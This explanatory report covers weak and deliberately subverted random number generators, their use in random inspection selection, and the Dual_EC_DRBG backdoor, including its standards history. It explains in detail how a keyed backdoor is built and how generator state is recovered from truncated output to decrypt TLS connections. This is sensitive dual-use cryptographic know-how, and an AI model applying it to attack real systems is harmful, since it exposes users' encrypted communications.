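# Weak and subverted random number generators, and what they mean for choosing treaty inspections at random

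## What makes a random number generator trustworthy, and how can it fail unnoticed?

A random number generator (RNG) is a device or program whose output nobody should be able to predict. Encryption software uses this output to make secret keys, and lotteries, clinical trials and audits use it to pick winners, patients and files. An arms control inspectorate can use it to decide which of many sites to visit. In most of these uses, somebody would benefit from knowing the numbers early. The user may never notice that the numbers can be predicted, because a predictable sequence can look just like an unpredictable one.

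### From noise to output

A computer only follows instructions, so anything unpredictable in its output has to come from outside. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a current standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this happens. The process starts with physical noise, such as heat noise in a circuit or the slightly irregular rhythm of a ring oscillator (a loop of logic gates that keeps switching on and off). System times and mouse movements can also be used, though their unpredictability is harder to measure. Hardware or software turns the noise into bits, runs health tests to catch a breakdown, and often processes the bits to reduce bias. Together these parts form an entropy source. Its bits supply the seed, the secret starting value of a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG).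 This algorithm stretches the short seed into a long stream of bits, from which applications take their numbers.

According to *Randomness Requirements for Security*, a guide for internet engineers (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), a generator needs only a few hundred random bits at start-up or once a day, which a person could produce by tossing a coin. The drawback is that millions of keys may depend on those bits.

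Entropy, measured in bits, is a measure of how hard a value is to guess. A value with n bits of entropy takes about 2^n guesses. A 15-bit seed has 32,768 possible values, which is all that a programming error left in Debian's version of the OpenSSL encryption library. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tries a billion seeds a second would try every 15-bit seed in 33 millionths of a second, but would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit seed.

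Long output does not make up for a short seed. In an example from Eastlake and colleagues, a generator with an 8-bit seed produces 128-bit keys, so an attacker can find every possible key by running it 256 times. A generator is also weak if one output is much more likely than the others. In another of their examples, a generator returns zero half the time and a random 128-bit value otherwise. Each output carries about 64 bits by the usual average measure (Shannon entropy), yet an attacker who always guesses zero is right half the time. Cryptographers therefore prefer min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value. If that value has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p, which is one bit in this example. The NIST standard also uses min-entropy. If an entropy source delivers 8-bit samples with five bits of min-entropy each, a designer who wants 128 bits has to collect 26 samples,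 not 16.

After it is seeded, a deterministic generator computes everything from an internal state held in memory. Project Bullrun's *Background on DRBGs and back doors* (2014) describes this process with two functions, one that updates the state, S(i+1) = f(S(i)), and one that produces the output, R(i) = g(S(i)). Neither step involves chance, so anyone who learns a single state can use f and g to compute all later output until the generator takes in fresh entropy. It must therefore be impossible in practice to run g backwards and recover the state from the output, and a hidden way of doing so is called a backdoor.

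### Looking random and being unpredictable

In one simple generator, the owner picks a secret starting number s and puts it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random and which nobody knows how to reverse. The owner then hashes s + 1, s + 2 and so on, and joins the results together. The stream has equal shares of ones and zeros, shows no visible pattern between neighbouring bits, and passes every standard statistical test. But anyone who knows s can predict all of it. The thousandth block, for example, is the hash of s + 999.

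The standard tests cannot detect this difference. The best-known suite, NIST's SP 800-22, applies 15 tests to a sequence that is typically a million bits long. One test counts the 1s, another counts runs of the same bit, and each compares its result with what chance would give. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, points out that the output of standard cryptographic algorithms passes even when there is no secret seed, and therefore no security. He also found that none of the sample generators in the suite's documentation is secure, though many pass. In one, each new bit is the exclusive-or of the previous bit and the bit 127 places back (0 if the two agree, 1 if they differ), so anyone who has seen 127 bits in a row can calculate the rest. Another repeats a byte every 1,024 bytes, a flaw that statistical tests should catch but the suite misses.

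The tests also reject output that nobody could have predicted. Genuine die rolls fail them badly when typed into a file as the characters 1 to 6, and Saarinen expects good physical noise sources to fail too if their output is tested before any processing.

Cryptographers set a stronger test, in which an observer receives a sequence either from the generator or from an ideal source of coin flips and has to say which. Under the NIST standard, if the generator has a security strength of s bits and the observer can carry out 2^w computations (with w no greater than s), the chance of a right answer should not exceed 1/2 + 2^(w−s−1), apart from a negligible term. With s = 128 and w = 80, this limit is 1/2 + 2^−49. With s and w both equal to 15, it reaches 1, because the observer can try all 32,768 seeds and see whether one of them fits. A hashed counter with a 15-bit start would pass all 15 statistical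 tests but fail this one almost immediately. No laboratory can run the stronger test on a sealed device, since it covers every method an observer might think of, so the case for a generator has to come from its design and from evidence about its seed.

A failure of this kind went unnoticed for more than three years in an Australian voting system, even though the numbers that exposed it were public. The Australian Capital Territory publishes its electronic votes. To hide the order in which people had cast them, its eVACS software gave each vote a random-looking number and sorted the votes by that number. In March 2024 the territory put the source code for that year's election online. Culnane, Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024*, read the code and found that it used a 32-bit seed in which about three bits were always zero,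 leaving about 537 million possible seeds. They generated the numbers that each seed would produce and compared them with the published ones, which took a few minutes on a home computer. This gave them the order of nearly all the electronic votes in the 2020 election, so anyone who had noted who voted third at a polling place could look up that person's ballot.

### Weak and subverted generators

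Nothing in that report suggests that anyone intended the eVACS seed to be small. The generator was weak, meaning that an error made its output predictable to anyone who found the error. A subverted generator is one that somebody has deliberately made predictable.

A saboteur can plant an ordinary weakness in a generator, such as a short seed, and keep quiet about it. This takes little effort and is easy to explain away, but any rival who finds the flaw can use it too, including against the saboteur's own side. A backdoor that needs a secret key avoids that risk. According to Saarinen, such a backdoor generally requires a trapdoor function of the kind used in public-key encryption, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator, for example, repeatedly squares a number modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes. If a published standard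 requires every user to take the same n, whoever chose it may have kept the primes, which would serve as the key to a backdoor. Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST removed from its recommendations in 2014, allowed for a similar secret based on elliptic curves.

From the outside, a weak generator can be impossible to distinguish from a subverted one. Suppose two programmers each deliver the hashed counter with a 15-bit start, one through carelessness and one for money, and their code is identical. A reviewer can prove that the seed is too short, but evidence of motive has to come from letters, contracts and testimony. With a keyed backdoor, a reviewer can see where a key would fit without learning whether anyone has it. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 18031:2011 includes a generator named after Micali and Schnorr and prints default values of n without their prime factors. Saarinen thinks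 it likely that those unknown primes form a backdoor. The suspicion is reasonable, but the printed values cannot prove that anyone kept the primes.

### Choosing inspections by lot

Suppose a treaty lists 100 sites, which might be chemical plants, missile bases or data centres, and inspectors can visit only ten. They number the sites and have a program draw ten numbers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to select certain plant sites at random, according to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011). An OPCW presentation says that staff correct and then freeze the data on the plants before the Director-General runs the selection program.

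A host (the party whose sites are open to inspection) that knew the ten numbers beforehand would keep anything forbidden at the other ninety sites. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) makes the same point about election audits, where a cheat who knows which ballots officials will recount can alter the rest. Even partial knowledge of the selection can be enough to cheat. A selection is therefore fair only if nobody can predict the draw before the host is committed, nobody can bias it, and everyone can check it afterwards.

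Whether a host can predict a draw depends mostly on the seed's entropy and on when the seed is created. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten sites from 100, and Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, calculates that a completely random choice among them takes 44 random bits. A program with a 15-bit seed can produce at most 32,768 of those lists, and a host with a copy of the program can generate them all. If the inspectors visit the sites in the order drawn, the first visit leaves about 330 possible lists, the second leaves three or four, and after the third the host will usually know the remaining seven sites. Calandrino and colleagues advise officials to create the seed only after the results under audit can no longer be changed. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted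 Single Party*, apply this rule to private test sets for AI models. The owner of the test first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes a hidden choice so that the owner can reveal it later but not change it. A public random value, generated only after that, determines which questions the owner must disclose.

A party can bias a draw without being able to predict it. If it runs the draw in private, it can repeat it and announce the most convenient result. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a party with ten bad items among 1,000, facing a sample of 100, escapes detection with probability 0.35 in one honest draw and 0.88 if it can make five draws and show the best. Bias can also arise by mistake. For audio voting, the eVACS software chose which ballot column to offer first by dividing a random number from 0 to 255 by the number of columns and using the remainder. Most electorates had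 nine columns. Since 256 is not a multiple of nine, each of the first four columns had 29 chances in 256 of being offered first, and each of the other five had 28.

Eastlake's procedure is a good model for making a draw checkable. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses it to fill a ten-seat committee from roughly 100 volunteers. The organisers publish a numbered list of the volunteers and name some lotteries that have not yet been drawn. When the winning numbers come out, anyone can join them into a string, hash it together with a counter, and divide each result by the number of people still in the pool. The remainder gives the next member. The hashes are 128-bit numbers, so the unevenness found in eVACS is negligible here. This is the same hashed counter that was useless as a secret generator once somebody knew its starting value. Here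 the starting value is public, but the draw is still fair because that value did not exist when the list closed.

Key generation cannot be this open. A key has to stay secret for as long as the messages it protects matter, so its owner cannot publish the seed for others to repeat the calculation. But an inspection list becomes known as soon as the inspectors act on it, and if each draw uses a fresh seed, as Calandrino and colleagues recommend, the old seed can be published too. NIST runs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value about once a minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists among its aims stopping auditors from biasing a selection and the people under audit from knowing it in advance. Because the beacon's values are public, they would be worthless as keys, and NIST warns against using them that way.

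There is a limit to how open a draw can be when inspectors are checking physical sites. A commitment can fix every byte of a data set, but a host that has declared 100 sites can still empty one between the announcement of the draw and the inspectors' arrival. Inspectors therefore have good reason to keep the list secret and name each site only when they set out for it. Until then, the list, or the seed that generates it, is stored on somebody's equipment.

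## How does the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor work?

If one party supplies the equipment that holds a secret inspection list, the others have to ask whether that party can predict the equipment's random numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) is the clearest published example of a generator that makes this possible. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST published it in a standard in 2006. The algorithm uses two public constants, P and Q. Whoever chose them could also have kept a third number, d. Anyone who has d can use a short stretch of the generator's output to calculate everything it will produce next.

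### Points on a curve

P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, which here is a set of pairs of whole numbers (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. The usual version of the generator uses NIST's curve P-256, where p is slightly less than 2^256, so each coordinate fills 256 bits. About half of the possible x values belong to points on the curve, and each of these has two y values, one the negative of the other.

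*A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* (Brown and Gjøsteen, 2007) describes how to add two points on the curve. The line through them meets the curve at a third point, and reversing the sign of that point's y-coordinate gives the sum. When adding a point to itself, the line is the tangent at that point. Mathematicians write sP for the sum of s copies of P and call the operation scalar multiplication. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous, because it can keep doubling. For example, it can compute 100P as 64P + 32P + 4P, with six doublings and two additions.

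Finding s from P and sP is hard. This is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the best general textbook methods take about 2^128 steps on P-256. The attack on Dual_EC_DRBG doesn't need to solve it, because it relies only on the fact that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The points d(sQ) and s(dQ) are the same, since each is the sum of ds copies of Q.

### From one output to the next state

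The generator's internal state is a 256-bit number s. If x(·) means "the x-coordinate of", and if we ignore for now that the generator drops a few bits, each step consists of two calculations:

- output: r = x(sQ)
- next state: s′ = x(sP)

Anyone who sees r can work out the point sQ, but recovering s from either sQ or s′ requires solving a discrete logarithm problem. Each calculation is therefore safe on its own, and the danger comes from a possible relation between P and Q.

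Suppose that P = dQ and that an attacker knows d. The attacker sees r, puts it into the curve equation to find y, and now has the point R = sQ. (The equation also allows −R, but this makes no difference, because a point and its negative have the same x-coordinate.) The attacker then multiplies R by d:

dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, s′. The attacker does not know s and cannot work backwards to earlier outputs, but can run the generator forwards indefinitely. This matters because many protocols send one number from the generator unencrypted, as a nonce (a number used once), and then take a secret key from the same stream.

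A toy version of the attack uses whole numbers modulo 23 instead of points, and powers instead of multiples. Let Q = 2 and d = 3, so that P = 2^3 = 8. A generator in state 4 outputs 2^4 = 16. Its next state is 8^4 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The attacker sees only the 16 and computes 16^3, which is also 4,096 and so gives the same state, 2. The attacker can then predict the next output, 2^2 = 4. The state after that is 8^2 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and the output is 2^18, which leaves 13. The attacker can calculate these without seeing any more output.

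A designer can create such a pair starting from either point. It is simplest to choose Q and d and publish P = dQ, but in the NIST standard P is the curve's usual base point, which was already fixed. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) explains that the designer can instead pick a secret e, publish Q = eP, and compute d as the inverse of e. In the toy version, the designer starts with P = 8, picks e = 4 and publishes Q = 8^4, which is 2 modulo 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so 4d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, which gives d = 3 again.

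### The missing 16 bits

The real generator discards the top 16 bits of the 256-bit x-coordinate and outputs the other 240 (30 bytes). The attacker has to guess the missing bits and test each guess against further output.

The toy version can truncate its outputs in a similar way by printing only the remainder of each on division by 8. The outputs 16 and 4 then appear as 0 and 4. An attacker who sees the 0 knows that the full number was 0, 8 or 16, and can rule out 0 because no power of 2 is divisible by 23. If the number was 8, the next state would be 8^3 = 6 modulo 23, and the next output would be 2^6 = 18 modulo 23, which prints as 2. If it was 16, the next state would be 2 and the next output would be 4, which prints as 4. The generator prints 4, so the number was 16 and the state is 2.

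On P-256 there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to fill in the missing bits. About half give an x-coordinate that matches no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,768 candidates. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by d, computes the output that would follow, and compares it with what the generator produced.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, made this attack public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, they report testing it by choosing a random secret and replacing the official Q with their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output (one full block of 30 bytes and two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state. They may have been slightly lucky, because a wrong candidate has one chance in 65,536 of matching two bytes, so with about 32,768 candidates the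 chance of at least one false match is about 39%. Checking a few more bytes removes this risk.

Exploiting the backdoor takes little computation. Adamantiadis (2013), in *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, published a working demonstration that uses self-generated points and recovers the state from a 30-byte output in less than 20 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. A later team rewrote the arithmetic and cut the time to under four seconds.

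### Why only the designer can get in

P and Q are public, and some d with P = dQ must exist. On P-256 this is true of any two points (apart from the curve's zero point), even if somebody chose them honestly. But finding d from P and Q is the discrete logarithm problem again. In the toy version, an outsider can find d by trying 2^1, 2^2 and 2^3. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study of the later attack on Juniper's firewalls, points out that an outsider who could find d on the real curve could break elliptic-curve cryptography in general. The generator's output can therefore be predictable to its designer but, as far as anyone has shown publicly, not to anyone else, even someone who has read the whole specification.

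Shumow and Ferguson said that nobody had explained where Q came from, so outsiders could not tell whether the designer knew the secret. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

The designer could have settled the matter by generating Q in a way that others could check. One method is to hash a published, ordinary phrase and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q, trying another hash if no point has that x. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A designer who generates Q this way does not know the d that relates it to P, and trying thousands of phrases would not help, because d would be equally unknown for each resulting point. P needs protection too, because a designer who could choose P after the hash had fixed Q could pick d and set P = dQ. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, two employees of the Canadian company Certicom, described this remedy in a patent application in January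 2005. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), they asked for a P that was either verifiable or already established. The final standard told users how to generate their own points but advised them not to, and products that used their own points could not receive US government certification.

Shumow and Ferguson also suggested two other repairs, creating a new random Q for each copy of the generator or discarding about half of each x-coordinate instead of 16 bits. The second repair would force an attacker who knows d to try some 2^128 completions for each block, which is as hard as finding d.

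### The bias found in 2006

The generator has another flaw, which researchers discovered before the backdoor became public and which anyone can exploit without knowing a secret. A 240-bit output block can come from any point whose x-coordinate ends in those 240 bits. Blocks have 65,536 such points on average, but some have a few hundred more or fewer. Blocks with more points come up slightly more often, so the output is not quite uniform.

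Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, turned this into a test. They generated 1.32 million blocks with Dual_EC_DRBG and counted the points behind each one. The average was 65,537, one more than truly random blocks would give. An observer can count the points behind an unknown block and guess "Dual_EC_DRBG" if there are more than 65,536. They calculated that this guess is right 50.08% of the time for one block, and 54.9% of the time for the average of 4,000 blocks, which took about two and a half hours to analyse on a PC. In March of that year, Kristian Gjøsteen had already shown how to predict the next bit with an advantage of 0.0011 over guessing.

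These advantages, though small, are far larger than cryptographers accept. The test on 4,000 blocks takes about 2^28 operations. By the measure in the current NIST standard, an observer with that much computing power should beat a coin toss by no more than about 2^−101 against a generator with 128-bit security, but this test beats it by 0.049.

The practical harm is less clear. Brown and Gjøsteen argue that the bias is harmless when the generator supplies only keys and nonces, and an attacker who knows about the bias but not d is still far from being able to guess a 256-bit key. But the flaw weakened the only argument for using the generator. Even with every known optimisation, it runs about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the same standard. Green (2013), in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, notes that only a mathematical proof of security would justify such a slow design,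 and that NIST did not provide one.

Brown and Gjøsteen later gave a security proof that depends on three conjectures. One is that a truncated x-coordinate looks like random bits, which they show is false when the generator drops only 16 bits. The proof also assumes that Q is a random point, independent of everything else. A designer who computed Q from a secret e would violate that assumption, so the proof does not apply to a generator with a backdoor. Bernstein and colleagues observe that outputting far fewer bits per step, the obvious way to fix the bias, would also have closed the backdoor.

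### Breaking encrypted web connections

Knowing d is useful only to an attacker who also sees enough raw output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether real software reveals enough in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). TLS is the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with "https". When a browser connects, the server sends a nonce with 28 random bytes and usually a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, both unencrypted. In the connections that the researchers studied, the server also picks a secret number and sends the browser a value computed from it, and the two sides use these to derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper who recovers the generator's state from the unencrypted bytes can predict the secret number and derive the same keys, checking each guess against the value that the server sent. The attack also works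 on traffic recorded years earlier.

The nonce alone provides 28 bytes instead of 30, so the attacker has to guess 32 missing bits, which leaves about 2^31 candidate points instead of 2^15. Each further missing byte multiplies the work by 256, and the study of the Juniper attack puts the practical minimum at about 26 bytes.

The team examined four TLS libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use to make encrypted connections. Two were the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, which used Dual_EC_DRBG by default. The generator was optional in the other two, Microsoft Windows's SChannel and a version of OpenSSL made for US government certification.

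Nobody on the team knew d for the official points, so they picked a random e, computed a new Q as eP, and inverted e to get d. They then put the new Q into each library. This was fairly easy for OpenSSL because its source code is public. BSAFE for C contained tables with more than a thousand precomputed multiples of P and Q, and the team had to identify each entry and compute a replacement. BSAFE for Java came as a scrambled, digitally signed file, and they had to bypass its checks against tampering. On Windows they wrote a program that replaced Q in the memory of the running system. They then recorded and decrypted connections made with the altered libraries. Someone who knows d for the official points could attack BSAFE and SChannel as sold.

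Although OpenSSL held a government certificate, a bug in its self-test shut Dual_EC_DRBG down as soon as a program started it. The team concluded that perhaps nobody had ever used OpenSSL's version successfully. But the fix was obvious and some manufacturer might have made it privately, so they fixed the bug and attacked the repaired code.

These are the longest times each attack by Checkoway and colleagues could take on a cluster of 16 server processors:

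| Library and situation | Candidates to test | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 30 × 2^15 | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 2^31 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 2^31 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using one connection only | 2^33 | 3 hours |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only the clock's microseconds unknown | 2^15, then 2^20 | about 1 second |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number also unknown | 2^15, then 2^35 | 83 minutes |

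The mathematics is the same in every row, and the differences come from programming decisions that most engineers would consider harmless. BSAFE for C saves leftover bytes from one request for the next, to avoid wasting output that is slow to generate. The session identifier and the nonce therefore come from one continuous stream, and together they always contain a complete 30-byte block. The attacker does not know where the block begins, but there are only 30 possible positions. BSAFE for Java fills its session identifier with a fixed label and a copy of part of the nonce, so the attacker sees only 28 useful bytes. An eavesdropper can also use the label to identify servers that run the library.

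SChannel generates its secret number before the nonce, and the attack can predict only output generated after the output the attacker has seen. The attacker must therefore start from an earlier connection or from the session identifier, whose first four bytes SChannel replaces with their remainder after division by 20,000. However, Windows keeps the same secret number for two hours, so one success lets the attacker decrypt every connection that uses it in that period.

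OpenSSL was the only one of the four that mixed extra data into the state before each request. This data was the time in seconds and microseconds, a counter, and the process number the operating system gives the program. TLS sends the time in seconds, so if the attacker also knows the counter and process number, only the microseconds are left to guess, which takes about a million tries. An unknown process number adds 15 bits to guess, and each unknown bit of the counter doubles the time again. With enough unknown data, the attack becomes impractical even for someone who knows d.

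The edition of the standard also affects whether such extra data stops the attack. In the 2006 edition, the generator combines the state s with a hash of the extra data before multiplying by P. An attacker who has recovered sQ can compute sP, but the generator multiplies P by the altered number instead of s. There is no obvious way to get that result from sP, even if the attacker knows the extra data. A revision in March 2007 added one more state update at the end of every request, so the generator moves to x(sP) before mixing in the extra data. The attacker knows x(sP) and can continue by guessing the extra data. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster sequence that would have given this protection without helping an attacker. None of the attacks in the table needed the revision.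 OpenSSL came close to needing it, but its session identifier takes 32 bytes from a single request, two more than one block, which was enough to recover the state under either edition.

Breaking one connection can let an attacker impersonate the server in later ones. Some servers prove their identity with a type of digital signature (DSA or its elliptic-curve version) that uses a fresh secret random number each time. Anyone who learns this number for a single signature can calculate the server's long-term signing key. The team also recovered such keys.

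A typical attack uses electricity costing an estimated thousandth of a cent to one dollar. To finish within a second on average, an attacker would need 16 ordinary processors for BSAFE for C, but more than 100,000 for a single SChannel connection. In a scan of the internet, 21.8 million servers answered, and only 720 of them carried the label of BSAFE's Java version. The C version has no label by default, so the scan could not count its users. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run SChannel, but Windows does not use Dual_EC_DRBG unless an administrator selects it.

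In May 2014 Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said at a conference that critics had never generated their own parameters and shown a recovery in real life. Checkoway and colleagues had done both in a paper posted the month before.

### Extended Random

The two missing bytes in the TLS nonce mainly hinder mass surveillance. Breaking BSAFE for Java on a million servers, at up to 64 minutes each, could take the 16-processor cluster about 120 years. If the nonces were long enough to reveal a whole block, the search would shrink from 2^31 candidates to 2^15, and the same job might take less than a day. The difference is even greater for versions of the generator that use larger curves, because their output blocks are 368 or 504 bits long and an ordinary 224-bit nonce leaves far too much to guess.

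In 2008 Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed an addition to TLS called Extended Random, which lets both sides send longer nonces. The US Department of Defense had requested it and funded the work. The stated reason was that a nonce should be at least twice as long as the security level, for example 256 bits for 128-bit security. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) finds no benefit in the extra length. If a server with a sound generator produced 10^18 nonces of 224 bits, the chance of any repeat would be less than 1 in 10^31. The page leaves open whether the NSA wrongly believed that longer nonces improved security or wanted to make Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit.

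Extended Random does no damage by itself, because longer nonces from a sound generator give an eavesdropper no useful information. It was also not the only proposal of its kind. *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?* (Ptacek, 2015) lists five that have the same effect, including a general framework by another author. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, did not adopt Extended Random as a standard.

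Even so, Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE for Java, switched off by a single variable. When they changed the variable, the feature worked, and the library took the nonce and the extra random bytes from the generator in one request, which is ideal for an attacker. They had no evidence at the time that RSA had shipped a version with the feature switched on, although an earlier survey of internet traffic had found that about one connection in 77,000 requested it. None of the times in the table depend on the feature.

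Evidence of a shipped version turned up by accident three years later, when a Google engineer was investigating why some Canon printers failed when browsers tried a new version of TLS (Benjamin 2017). The printers used BSAFE, which identified Extended Random by the number 40, and the new version of TLS used that number for something else. Green, who had worked on the 2014 experiments, concluded in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* (2017) that RSA had supplied commercial customers with a version in which the feature was active. He had previously thought that it might exist only in a special edition for the US government, which would have made an espionage motive less likely, but the printers were ordinary consumer models. He thought that the feature had probably disappeared everywhere else and remained in the printers because their software is so rarely updated, not because the NSA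 had been targeting them.

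## How did a suspect generator become a standard, and what is known about intent?

Three standards bodies approved Dual_EC_DRBG between 2005 and 2007, although several people involved had asked where the point Q came from or knew why it mattered. Much of this history is public because NIST released emails, drafts and meeting notes after freedom of information requests. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) lists the released documents.

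### Three standards bodies

The first body was X9, a committee that writes financial industry standards under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It began work on X9.82, a standard for random number generation, in 1998 and made little progress for five years. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, recalls that the work eventually became mainly a US government project, run by NIST and the NSA (Kelsey, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides from December 2013). The committee added Dual_EC_DRBG in 2003. The NSA had supplied the algorithm and the points P and Q. NIST's staff knew more about other kinds of cryptography and concentrated on the generators based on those (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014, reporting the findings of an outside review).

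The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was writing its own standard, without Dual_EC_DRBG. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft in 2003, 19 approved it. The United States submitted a comment objecting to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on the unfinished X9.82, which already contained the P and Q that NIST later published. Bernstein and colleagues, who found the comment, describe what followed as a blunt takeover. The standard ISO published in 2005 included Dual_EC_DRBG.

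NIST then produced Special Publication (SP) 800-90, which had much the same text as X9.82. It released a draft on 16 December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and published the standard in June 2006. X9 approved the final version of X9.82 in 2007.

Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, argue that the NSA started with ANSI and ISO to avoid scrutiny. ANSI membership is expensive and only national standards bodies can join ISO, so few academic cryptographers saw the early drafts. The lack of scrutiny is well documented, but the motive is less certain, because X9 had been working on its standard for five years before anyone added Dual_EC_DRBG. Kelsey says NIST started its own series partly because academics could not see the X9 documents.

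Readers of SP 800-90 also could not easily learn who had designed the generator. The publication listed Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker as its authors, and Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the generator's source.

### Where Q came from

On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July, to ask about Q. Johnson replied that P was the curve's usual base point and that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". Whoever held that private key could easily compute d, the number that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could have been a standard point like P, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

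Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, understood that a backdoor was possible by January 2005. Their patent application described both a remedy and a use for the backdoor. A trusted administrator who held the secret could recover keys for law enforcement. The application also mentioned the random values that TLS sends unencrypted. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that the two men told the ANSI group. Brown later wrote that he had tried to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", and had expected the publicity to make the proposers withdraw the default points.

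The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005 to check whether it should be kept secret. The department recommended against secrecy in February 2006, and the application went online that July, a month after NIST published the standard. The department's decision is weak evidence either way about a backdoor. It could have asked for a secrecy order to protect one, but the officials who handled the application may not have known of any.

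Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem in the ANSI group in 2005, two years before he and Dan Shumow described it publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. It added that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

The obvious solution was to replace the default points with new ones generated in a way that anyone could check. Kelsey says the group did not see a real threat, and that at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. The group therefore kept the NSA's points and added instructions for generating others. The rule that denied certification to products with other points was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, so nobody wrote it to defeat Ferguson's objection, although it had that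 effect. Kelsey knows of nobody who used alternative points.

The bias in the output gave NIST another reason to change the design. Kristian Gjøsteen reported it in March 2006, after the deadline for comments, but NIST was still acting on other late comments that month. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the 2014 review, found that the NSA told NIST no correction was necessary and that NIST accepted this. NIST learned only later that the correction would also have closed the backdoor.

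### Why the 2007 warning changed little

After Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Wired* that nobody should use Dual_EC_DRBG under any circumstances. NIST replied in a letter that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm for now.

NIST staff told the 2014 reviewers that they had thought a backdoor unlikely and that the Department of Defense was already using the generator. One of them said that NIST had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST could not settle the first question by studying the algorithm, but the answer to the second had been clear since 2005.

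Bernstein and colleagues write that by the end of 2007, cryptographers outside the government regarded Dual_EC_DRBG as dead. But it remained on NIST's list of approved generators, and NIST eventually certified more than 50 products that included it. Manufacturers had no obligation to remove it, and many of their customers would have had no reason to follow a debate among specialists.

### The 2013 disclosures and the RSA contract

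On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for public-key technology. The *Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers found in 2007, and that it had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but its description fitted no other standard, and the newspaper named the generator a few days later.

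NIST reopened the standard for comment on 10 September and soon afterwards advised everyone to stop using the generator. It released a draft without Dual_EC_DRBG on 21 April 2014. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* gives 24 June 2015 as the date of the final revision, which removed the generator after nine years in the standard.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA, whose BSAFE library used Dual_EC_DRBG by default (Menn 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*). Its sources were two people familiar with the contract. According to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*, the sum was more than a third of what the division that sold BSAFE had earned the previous year. Reuters also reported that business managers, not RSA's technical staff, had made the decision.

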